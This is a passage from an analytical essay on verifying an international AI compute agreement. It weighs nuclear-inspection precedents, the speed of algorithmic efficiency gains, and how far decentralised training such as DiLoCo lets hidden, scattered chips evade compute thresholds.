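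This success relied on how hard it is to obtain fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Producing it requires large plants or gives off emissions that instruments can detect. Assembling the weapon is much harder to observe because it can be done in small laboratories. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material, which limits how many weapons a state can build and gives early warning that it is trying.

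Chip factories, like plants that produce fissile material, are hard to build in secret, so the nuclear record supports confidence that inspectors could control new chips. A data centre full of chips hidden years ago is more like a bomb workshop that already has its plutonium, and inspectors have no comparable record of success in finding such workshops.

The IAEA also largely failed to notice a much larger project, Iraq's secret nuclear programme, even though Iraq had agreed to inspections. The outside world learned its extent in 1991, after the Gulf War. Inspectors had concentrated on the sites that Iraq declared, while much of the work went on elsewhere. Soon afterwards, the case of North Korea showed how hard it is to check that a state has declared everything. A chip registry would have the same weakness.

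Governments improved nuclear monitoring after these failures. The discovery in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access in states that accept it. After the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's secret supply network was exposed, governments began combining trade and shipping data to find illicit purchases. Allison and Herzog observe that detection has tended to advance in bursts after a crisis. The parties to an AI agreement could copy the nuclear methods from the start, but they would still have to discover the weaknesses specific to chips. A missed AI project might do far more damage than Iraq's nuclear project, which never produced a bomb.

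Hidden chips also differ from nuclear weapons and materials in ways that favour inspectors. Unlike plutonium, which remains usable for a very long time, chips wear out and become outdated. A few thousand chips would do little for a state whose rivals had millions, while a few bombs can transform a state's security. But inspectors lose this second advantage if the rivals have stopped developing AI, and it would shrink if better methods let small numbers of chips do much more.

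A state seeking nuclear weapons may build up the necessary skills within a legal civilian programme, pursue the bomb in secret, or race for it openly. Allison and Herzog note that a state may switch from hiding to racing if it fears exposure. Similarly, a government whose hidden data centre was about to be discovered could expel the inspectors and seize the declared chips on its territory. A small secret violation would then become a large open one, and the other parties would need to be ready for that before they announced that they had found the site.

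This history doesn't give a probability that one could apply to chips, because nobody can count the secret programmes that were never found, and the known cases are too few and too different from one another. Allison and Herzog use a numerical index to compare the ability to detect a nuclear programme with the ability to hide one. They chose the starting values, 50 for detection and 20 for concealment, to represent a general view that detection is ahead, and they offer the index as a way to structure thinking about the problem. They also warn that AI may improve concealment faster than governments can improve detection.

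## How much do better algorithms reduce the compute a defector needs?

Hidden chips become more useful whenever someone finds a way to train an equally capable model with less compute. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which took 30.84 million H100 hours to train. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800s, chips with slower connections that Nvidia once sold to China. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates the two models' performance as similar, with DeepSeek-V3 perhaps better, but notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. If the figures are right, DeepSeek-V3 needed about an eleventh of the chip time.

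Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the compute needed falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, efficiency has risen tenfold. Despite the name, this measure also includes gains from better training data.

### Why the estimates differ

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early study, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

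The compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has fallen faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that it fell by a factor of about three each year, based on models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers have since put much more effort into post-training, in which the model practises particular tasks and learns to reason at length before answering.

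Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score for each model. They assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year's improvement in algorithms and data was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But the estimate of k came from only twelve models in three families, and the plausible range ran from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

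The highest estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. It comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Aaron Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least compute anyone had needed to reach each of several scores on a general index of ability. That compute fell twofold a year at one score and 30,000-fold at another. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted towards the scores Scher trusted most was 57-fold. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

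A few unusual models can greatly distort this method's results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that this implies a yearly improvement of 5¹², or more than 200 million times. One critic told Scher that such widely varying results showed the method was unreliable. Even so, the two made similar forecasts in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher expected that by late September 2026 someone would match a recent DeepSeek model with a twentieth of its training compute, and the critic expected about a thirteenth.

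Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measured how fast followers catch up with a capability that already exists. Ho and colleagues wanted to know how much the leading models were improving because of better methods, so they left out "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger one. A follower can learn from the leader's model and already knows that the goal is achievable, so catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier. Scher's measure is the relevant one for a defector who wants to copy an existing capability, but it is less informative about one who wants to overtake everyone.

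Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms, including post-training improvements, reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of 10 each year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. These estimates are imprecise, but even at the low end, a fixed limit on training compute would become looser every year.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train when the agreement begins. The ban no longer prevents this capability once training methods are 100 times as efficient. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, that takes log 100 ÷ log r years.

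The last column of the table uses a stricter test. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year.

| Yearly fall in the compute required | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time until 16 H100s could do the training in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 2.7 years |
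| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

Better algorithms also make hidden sites smaller. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10,000 H100s about nine and a half months. Satellites can often spot a site that size, which draws about 10 megawatts. If algorithms became a hundred times more efficient, 100 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time from inside a shipping container. A covert project would then be more likely to succeed and harder for inspectors to find.

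The table probably overstates how fast the compute requirement would fall under an agreement that works. The estimates come from years when AI companies were hiring rapidly and buying far more chips for experiments, and research would be slower under a freeze. They also cover only capabilities that someone had already reached. Nobody has trained a superintelligence, so nobody knows whether training one would at first take 10²⁶ FLOP or a million times more.

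### What a limit on training misses

A defector can download an open-weight model, for which another developer has already supplied most of the training compute, and train it further. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual post-training techniques improve performance by as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. For the first reasoning models, the estimated gain on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to about a tenfold increase, so a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would perform on those tests like one trained with 10²⁶.

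Treaty drafts pay little attention to further training of existing models. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four cap the size of training runs, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Only MIRI's sets a numerical limit on further training of an existing model, at 10²³ FLOP. Another would require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable. MIRI's limit is fairly tight, but 16 unmonitored H100s would reach it in six months and 10,000 hidden ones in seven hours.

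A defector can also get around the limit through distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. This takes much less compute than learning from raw text. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took only 3% of the compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself, but this doesn't matter to a defector if someone else has already trained the teacher. A copy is unlikely to be much better than its teacher, so distillation helps a defector reach the agreed limit more than go far beyond it. It also requires access to the teacher's answers, which most commercial AI services sell to anyone.

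The third gap is the compute a model uses when it runs, which a training threshold doesn't count. A reasoning model can spend far more of this compute on a hard question than an older model would. Scher doesn't think the cost of running a model will stop many malicious users, and cites a study in which AI developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic replied that running costs still matter for more valuable tasks, which current models can barely do.

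A defecting government that wanted to run thousands of AI researchers around the clock would need many chips, so limits on chip ownership would constrain it in a way that a FLOP threshold on training doesn't. Counting chips is therefore more robust than counting training operations, although it cannot stop somebody from running a few copies of a dangerous model.

### Do the largest owners of compute stay ahead?

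Better algorithms also help everyone else. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary of a paper they wrote with Nicholas Brown, describes two effects. An "access effect" makes a given capability affordable to more people, and a "performance effect" lets a given budget buy more capability. Training an image classifier to a certain standard cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, because chips got cheaper and methods improved. By then the companies with the biggest budgets had moved on to more capable models. If everyone gets the same improvements, the largest owners of compute still reach each new capability first.

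There is good evidence that compute determines who leads. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It attributes 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute. The compute used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold in that period, while methods shared across the industry became only 7.5 times as efficient. The main analysis relies on a single test of general knowledge and reasoning, though a mathematics test gave similar results.

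An agreement can weaken this reply, however. Heim and Pilz note that the leaders lose their advantage when performance reaches a ceiling, because further improvements then help only those who are behind. Plan A would impose such a ceiling deliberately. Its licensed companies would have hundreds of times as many chips as a covert project, but they could not use them to exceed the agreed capability limit. The covert project could exceed it. The licensed companies could at least keep raising their ceiling and would be ready to resume at full speed. Under a complete halt, the largest owners of compute would get no performance effect.

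Staying ahead may also not be enough. A more capable AI could help its owner find and repair software flaws before a weaker AI exploited them. But a model that can help make a dangerous virus remains dangerous when somebody else has a better one. Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker so much that even a superior model would not provide a good defence.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

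A defector with few chips would benefit much less from algorithmic improvements if most of them work only in very large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that they do. The researchers trained small language models, removed known improvements and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for those they could not test brought the total to under a hundredfold at small scale, whereas the 2024 study had implied a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023.

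Most of the gap disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues looked at how the gains changed with scale. Before 2017, many language models used a design called an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. Transformers, which process a whole passage together, then replaced it. In a version of the experiments that Epoch AI discusses, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. By extending the trend to about 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the researchers could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

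This makes the usual yearly rates an unreliable guide to future progress. Transformers seem to become more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but only because developers train bigger ones, and the same models may show no yearly progress when measured against an earlier transformer. A defector who already uses transformers and has a fixed number of chips can't gain much more from the switch from LSTMs. If past progress was mostly of this kind, a freeze on chips would slow the fall in required compute, and the times in the table would be too short.

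*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference in two formulas. The standard assumption is that capability C is the product of algorithm quality A and training compute T:

C = A × T

In an extreme case of dependence on scale, it would instead be:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T both start at 100, in arbitrary units, and A rises to 10,000. Under the first formula, capability increases 100-fold. Under the second, it doesn't change, because T is still 100 and there is too little compute to exploit the better algorithm. A defector with few chips would have the same problem.

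This reply applies less to governments than to hobbyists. Even 16 H100s could complete a training run the size of those 2023 models in about three weeks, so a covert project would be working at a scale where transformers have a large advantage.

Recent models also show big compute savings at smaller scales. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, released seven and a half months after the older, did better on tests with about a tenth of the training compute. Part of the improvement came from reasoning for longer, which means the newer model needs more compute to run. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to reach one modest test score fell 50-fold in little more than two years.

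Epoch AI objects that the experiments extrapolate from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude and leave out post-training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found that changes in how performance scales with compute contributed very little to progress. The 88% figure covers a reconstruction of progress up to 2023 and excludes the methods behind today's reasoning models, so one reader overstated the evidence when defending Plan A on the grounds that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

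### How much compute does discovery take?

A covert project with few chips may also be able to find better algorithms of its own. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap equal to the total compute used to train the 2019 model GPT-2. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

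However, counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a new architecture. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of a University of Chicago team explains that the team reviewed past advances and concluded that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, while others work only in large ones. GPT-2, for example, was probably too weak to benefit from being trained to reason. Barnett also finds that among innovations that needed substantial resources, the amount needed has doubled each year.

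The transformer is a partial exception to the claim that big advances need big experiments. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in just over a minute, it was already 26 times as efficient as an LSTM. Researchers who knew what to build could therefore have seen the advantage with almost no compute. Finding the design and the right settings would still have taken many attempts, and the advantage at that scale would not have shown how much it would grow with more compute.

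Limits on compute would probably slow the discovery of better algorithms without stopping it. They would hold back a covert project most if it had to make its own discoveries. If licensed companies with millions of chips ran the compute-intensive tests and published the results, the covert project could skip that work.

### Lowering the threshold

Governments could respond to better algorithms by lowering the compute limit. They would have to halve it about every eight months to keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement, every four and a half months for a sixfold improvement, and every two months for a 60-fold one. Treaty negotiations rarely move that fast, so the agreement would need an automatic schedule for lowering the limit or a technical body with the power to change it.

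Each reduction in the limit would increase the burden on ordinary users. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would affect universities and companies but few households. A hundredfold reduction would lower the limit to about a sixth of one H100, roughly the speed of a single high-end gaming card from 2022. Inspectors would then have to register the computers of people who edit films or play games, along with those of hospitals and small laboratories.

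A lower limit also doesn't help inspectors find hidden sites, which are already hard to spot when they have fewer than about 10,000 H100s. A government could sign a treaty outlawing private clusters of 100 chips and still have no practical way to detect one in another country.

The authorities would also need to know how good the best methods were. A covert project can read everything that others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret, so the official threshold might be several improvements behind the project's methods. Slowing algorithmic research would avoid some of these problems, but an agreement limited to compute governance could not do that.

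### Would a defector learn the best methods?

A major AI power running a covert project could learn most current methods without spying. Its government could ask scientists at declared laboratories for advice, or transfer them to the project, where they would bring years of practical knowledge. Under a shared project, returning staff could bring back similar knowledge.

Publication has also spread many of the most important ideas. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic built their products on it. Leading companies have since become more secretive, but Plan A's publication rule would reverse this. A defector that stole model weights would get a strong model built with methods it didn't know, and could use that model's outputs to train its own models through distillation.

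Still, some algorithmic knowledge doesn't spread easily between developers. Mertens and colleagues estimate that industry-wide progress reduced the compute needed for a given performance by 7.5-fold from early 2023 to late 2024, or roughly threefold a year. Some differences between companies were larger. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, though DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient. The advantage appeared mainly in small models, the kind that a defector with few chips would train. A covert project that knew only the common methods might therefore need many times as much compute as the best developer.

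Secret knowledge doesn't fully explain these differences. Two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, even after the study adjusted for release date. Some companies may have concentrated on the abilities that the test measures. Microsoft, for example, trained its small Phi models on synthetic data, meaning text written by other AI models.

Data may be the hardest part to reproduce. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI doubts that their algorithms differ enough to explain such a gain, and thinks better data probably explains a large part of recent progress. Companies spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks that teach models to reason. A scientist can explain a new architecture in an afternoon but can't reproduce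 a huge library of these tasks from memory.

Plan A proposes that regulators steer companies towards improvements of this kind, such as large collections of practice tasks and methods designed for particular hardware. That might slow the spread to private groups and smaller states, but it would do less against a government that could order one of its own companies to hand over a copy.

### A method that needs far less compute

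All of this concerns gradual improvement of the methods companies use now. The sceptic in the 2024 thread made the stronger claim that much better algorithms remain undiscovered and might need a different kind of compute. Such an algorithm could make the chip count nearly irrelevant.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, defended a version of this claim in 2025. He thinks the route to AGI depends on researchers who experiment with very small models and publish their results and code. Once they develop a basic approach different from today's language models, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train superintelligence from scratch. Efforts to control a handful of giant companies would then target the wrong people. A critic of Plan A cited this argument and added that limits on giant clusters might gain time but could not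 prevent extinction by themselves.

The human brain is the usual evidence that such a method is possible. It runs on about 20 watts, while an H100 can draw 700. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by several orders of magnitude, but one common figure is 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the top speed of a single H100. At that rate, thirty years of human experience would come to about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is MIRI's proposed limit for a training run. A person learns from far less text than a language model does, so present methods are clearly not the most efficient possible.

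The brain's efficiency doesn't show that anyone is close to finding a better algorithm. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much of its efficiency comes from that inheritance or from physical features that a chip lacks. Researchers have had strong commercial reasons to look for more efficient methods for more than a decade. Epoch AI's reviewer suspects that very large gains without extra compute are hard to achieve, because somebody would probably have found them otherwise. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, gains at small scale totaled less than a hundredfold in over ten years, far short of what Byrnes expects.

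Past research may be a poor guide, though, because it was done while chips were becoming more plentiful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods that suit large scales because they expected to have more compute. A treaty that froze the number of chips would lead more researchers to look for methods that work well on small machines, and any success would undermine the treaty. This danger is one reason Plan A favors adding chips while restraining algorithms.

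Measurements of efficiency also start too late to warn of a new paradigm, because they need at least one model that has already reached the capability in question. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* notes that the progress that first makes a capability possible can be astronomically larger than the progress measured afterwards. An AlexNet-level classifier would have taken an enormous amount of compute with the methods of a few decades earlier, and no graph of falling compute requirements existed to show that the breakthrough was coming.

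Extending a trend therefore can't settle the disagreement. Byrnes's scenario is possible but has little direct support, and almost all the evidence that compute matters comes from the methods his scenario would replace. Even if he is right, owners of large data centres might get more from the new method than anyone with a single computer, and so stay ahead. But their lead would not protect people from a capability that is dangerous even in the hands of someone who is behind, and a verification system could not reliably find everyone who had it.

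A registry of specialised AI chips would then miss much of the hardware involved. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis, and say someone still needs to investigate whether a defector could use these to break an agreement. Gaming cards generally don't use the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that let inspectors cross-check the production of AI chips. Many companies sell gaming cards through ordinary shops. Neither these cards nor older general-purpose processors have the security features that remote monitoring would require.

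Controls on new chip production would also weaken. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a secret factory for simpler chips would be smaller and easier to build than today's factories. It would still be easier to find than the computers it supplied. If a dangerous model could run on a few ordinary machines, inspectors would have to search homes and offices, which already contain the machines a defector needs.

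## Can scattered chips do the work of one large data centre?

Most of the estimates so far treat a defector's hidden chips as if they were all in one well-connected building. A careful defector would spread them out, because small sites are much harder to find. Until recently, spreading them out would have made them nearly useless for training a leading model, since the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data. The sceptic in the 2024 thread thought federated learning might change this.

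Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, raises a similar objection to any rule that applies only above a certain amount of compute. A developer could split a large training run into pieces that each fall below the limit. At the time, it was unclear whether one run could use data centres with different owners or chips of different types. Developers have since done both, but with far less compute than the leading companies use.

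### Which kind of scattered training the objection needs

Federated learning trains a model while keeping each participant's data where it is. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes how many small devices can train a model in parallel and combine their work, either through a central server or directly with one another. The main attraction of federated learning is privacy. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives the examples of private conversations, data from cars and security-camera footage, which owners are reluctant to give to an AI company but might let a model learn from in this way.

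In distributed training, one operator uses chips at several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Companies have a strong reason to do this, because it is hard to get enough electricity for the largest runs in one place. In decentralised training, the chips belong to many independent owners, who may be volunteers or may be paid. Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish between distributed and decentralised training, because the two rely on the same techniques but cause different problems.

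The objection concerns secret defection, for which a government needs distributed training. The privacy of federated learning would help it little, because it would own the chips at every site and could collect its data beforehand. Decentralised training would suit it even less, because inspectors can join any project that is open to everyone. Decentralised training does threaten a government's ability to enforce an agreement at home. A large enough group of private owners could openly train a forbidden model, and there might be no single company to shut down.

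### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, the developer puts copies of the model on many groups of chips and gives each group a different share of the data. Each group calculates a gradient, which is a list of changes to the model's numbers that should improve its performance on that group's data. The groups then average their gradients, and every copy makes the same change before any copy starts the next step. A long run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

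A large model also doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips within each group must pass intermediate results to one another many times per step. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give typical speeds. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same data centre exchange tens. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousandth of what the links between servers carry. Signals take tens or hundreds of milliseconds to cross the internet, compared with a few microseconds inside a data centre.

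When chips train a model in lockstep, a single failure can interrupt the whole run. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Engineers can restart from a saved copy if they own all the machines and have a replacement at hand, but this is much harder if the machines are on different continents and their owners switch them off without warning.

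Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 by the ordinary method over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. These connections upload at about 60 megabits per second, so each exchange of updates would take about eight days.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

The method that changed this is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works in rounds:

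1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site compares its copy with the one it started from and sends out the difference.
4. The sites combine these differences into one update and apply it to the starting model.
5. Every site begins the next round from the updated model.

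Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give the formula for a variant of the method. Let θ be the shared model at the start of a round and θᵣ the copy at site r after its local steps. Site r then sends out Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, and with R sites the new shared model is:

θ(new) = θ − α(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R)/R

The number α determines how far the shared model moves. If α is 1, the new model is the average of all the copies.

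The DiLoCo researchers found that sites could take up to 500 local steps per round with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. Compression can cut it much further. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and each number in an update takes up two bytes. A full update is then 200 GB, which takes about 4.4 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. If the sender can compress it 150-fold, it takes less than two minutes. Over a run of 235,000 steps, about as many as DeepSeek-V3 needed, the uploads from each site would add up as follows:

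| What each site sends | Number of uploads | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full update after every step | 235,000 | 4.4 hours | 119 years |
| A full update after every 500 steps | 470 | 4.4 hours | 12 weeks |
| A compressed update after every 500 steps | 470 | 107 seconds | 14 hours |

The last row is a little optimistic. The sites that trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, exchanged updates every 30 steps, which would bring the total to about ten days. Even so, they spent only 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing.

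The compression leaves out most of each update. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a site sends only the 64 largest changes, each rounded to two bits, with another 12 bits to record its position in the block. That takes 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every number at four bytes each, a 146-fold reduction. With two-byte numbers, the reduction is 73-fold and the upload in the example takes nearly four minutes. The site keeps a running total of what it has left out and adds most of it to later updates, so little of the information is lost, though it arrives late.

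DiLoCo's main weakness is that it gets less efficient as the number of sites increases. Copies of the model that train on different data drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase lost the same fraction, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run in one data centre.

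*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a more robust version of the method, in which sites no longer have to wait for one another. Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In separate tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. Training continued when the researchers deliberately disabled whole groups of chips. Closing one site of a covert project would therefore not necessarily stop its training run, although finding the site would give inspectors proof that the run existed.

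### How large the published runs are

Several groups have trained models over the ordinary internet. The figures below estimate the training compute using a common rule of six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 33% on a test of general knowledge |
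| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 24% on the same test |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67% on the same test |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Close to a comparable run in one data centre |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | Stopped after about two days |

The test is multiple-choice with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Consilience did no better than chance, and INTELLECT-1 did only slightly better. Covenant-72B was the first large training run on scattered chips to produce a model comparable to one from a data centre. Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 66% on the test after training on nearly twice as many tokens as Covenant-72B.

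But Llama 2 came out in 2023, and training data have improved since then. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled. Covenant-72B also trailed K2, a slightly smaller model trained in one data centre. After both were trained further as chatbots, Covenant-72B scored 64% on a set of school mathematics problems and K2 scored 79%. Training over the internet has produced a model that is respectable by the standards of an older generation, but nobody has yet shown that it can produce a leading one.

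A high parameter count can make a run look bigger than it was. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls the model's training run the largest of its kind over the open internet, but it used about 700 times less compute than Covenant-72B. The run was a test of the system, and Cruz doesn't present the result as a finished model. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025. The company announced this in a press release and promised to publish the weights after retraining the model.

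The design behind Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B is still important because it removes DiLoCo's requirement that each site hold the whole model. Anyone who joined the Covenant-72B run, for example, needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. With Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B, each participant held only a few of the model's layers and passed results on to the next participant. This can get easier with larger models. As a model gets wider, the traffic between layers grows in proportion to the width, while the computation grows with its square, so the chips spend relatively less time waiting for data.

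Splitting the model let people with gaming cards contribute to Pluralis-8B, which is worrying for an agreement that tracks only specialised AI chips. So far, though, the computing power involved is tiny. Avraham and colleagues report that 330 contributors took part over 40 days. Together with a few machines run by the organisers, they did about as much computing as 20 H100s in a data centre would in that time. A network of that size would need more than four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

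The open networks also have points where a government could intervene. Pluralis admitted new machines through a single service, and participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. In mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues found that no training network was yet fully decentralised, although several developers were aiming for that.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest ordinary ones. The decentralised runs had been growing 20-fold a year and the ordinary ones fivefold, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will continue, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had the largest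 such network ever. At its peak speed, it would have taken 100 days to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute behind GPT-4.

This limit doesn't apply to a government with hidden chips, which doesn't have to recruit volunteers. The distance from the frontier is also less reassuring under an agreement than it is now. If the largest runs of late 2026 use 10²⁷ FLOP, Covenant-72B used about 2,000 times less compute than they do, but almost half of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training.

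### Why reinforcement learning needs less communication

The runs in the table were all pre-training runs, and pre-training is the hardest part of training to do on scattered chips. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely.

Most of the work is producing the attempts, and machines can do that without communicating with one another. Each machine needs a copy of the model and some problems. It sends back text, and even a very long solution takes up only tens of kilobytes, whereas the update in the earlier example was 200 GB. The machines have to download the adjusted model from time to time, but they can keep working with a version two to five steps out of date while it downloads.

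The largest example of decentralised training that Epoch AI describes is INTELLECT-2. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning. The scattered machines that produced attempts at tasks used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause might have been the reinforcement learning itself rather than the scattering. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

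Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* predicts that much of the compute in very large future projects will go to such attempts and to synthetic data, both of which are easier to divide between sites than pre-training. This makes open-weight models more useful to a defector, who can skip pre-training and do only the training that scattered chips do best. Running a finished model is even easier to divide, since each site can run its own copy.

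### What small sites could achieve

MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates how much training an operator could do by connecting many such clusters over ordinary internet connections. Rahman works at MIRI, so the study tests the institute's own proposal. The estimates rely on a computer model of training efficiency because nobody has done a training run of this kind.

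| Training compute reached | Cost of the hardware | Equivalent run in one data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The first column already allows for the losses from scattering. The smallest run slightly overshoots its target. The last column also allows for the poor balance between model size and the amount of data.

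The lowest threshold is therefore very easy to exceed. A wealthy individual could afford the $1.6 million, and the expense would be negligible for any state. Beyond that, returns fall steeply. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP costs more than 120 times as much but produces a model equivalent to one trained with only about three times the compute.

In most of the modelled runs, the largest loss from scattering came from averaging many copies of the AI. Rahman compares training to walking downhill. If two copies have gone down into neighbouring valleys, their average may be on the hill between them. At worst, averaging left only 15% of the compute's value. Long gaps between updates wasted another 2% to 10%, and compression about 1%.

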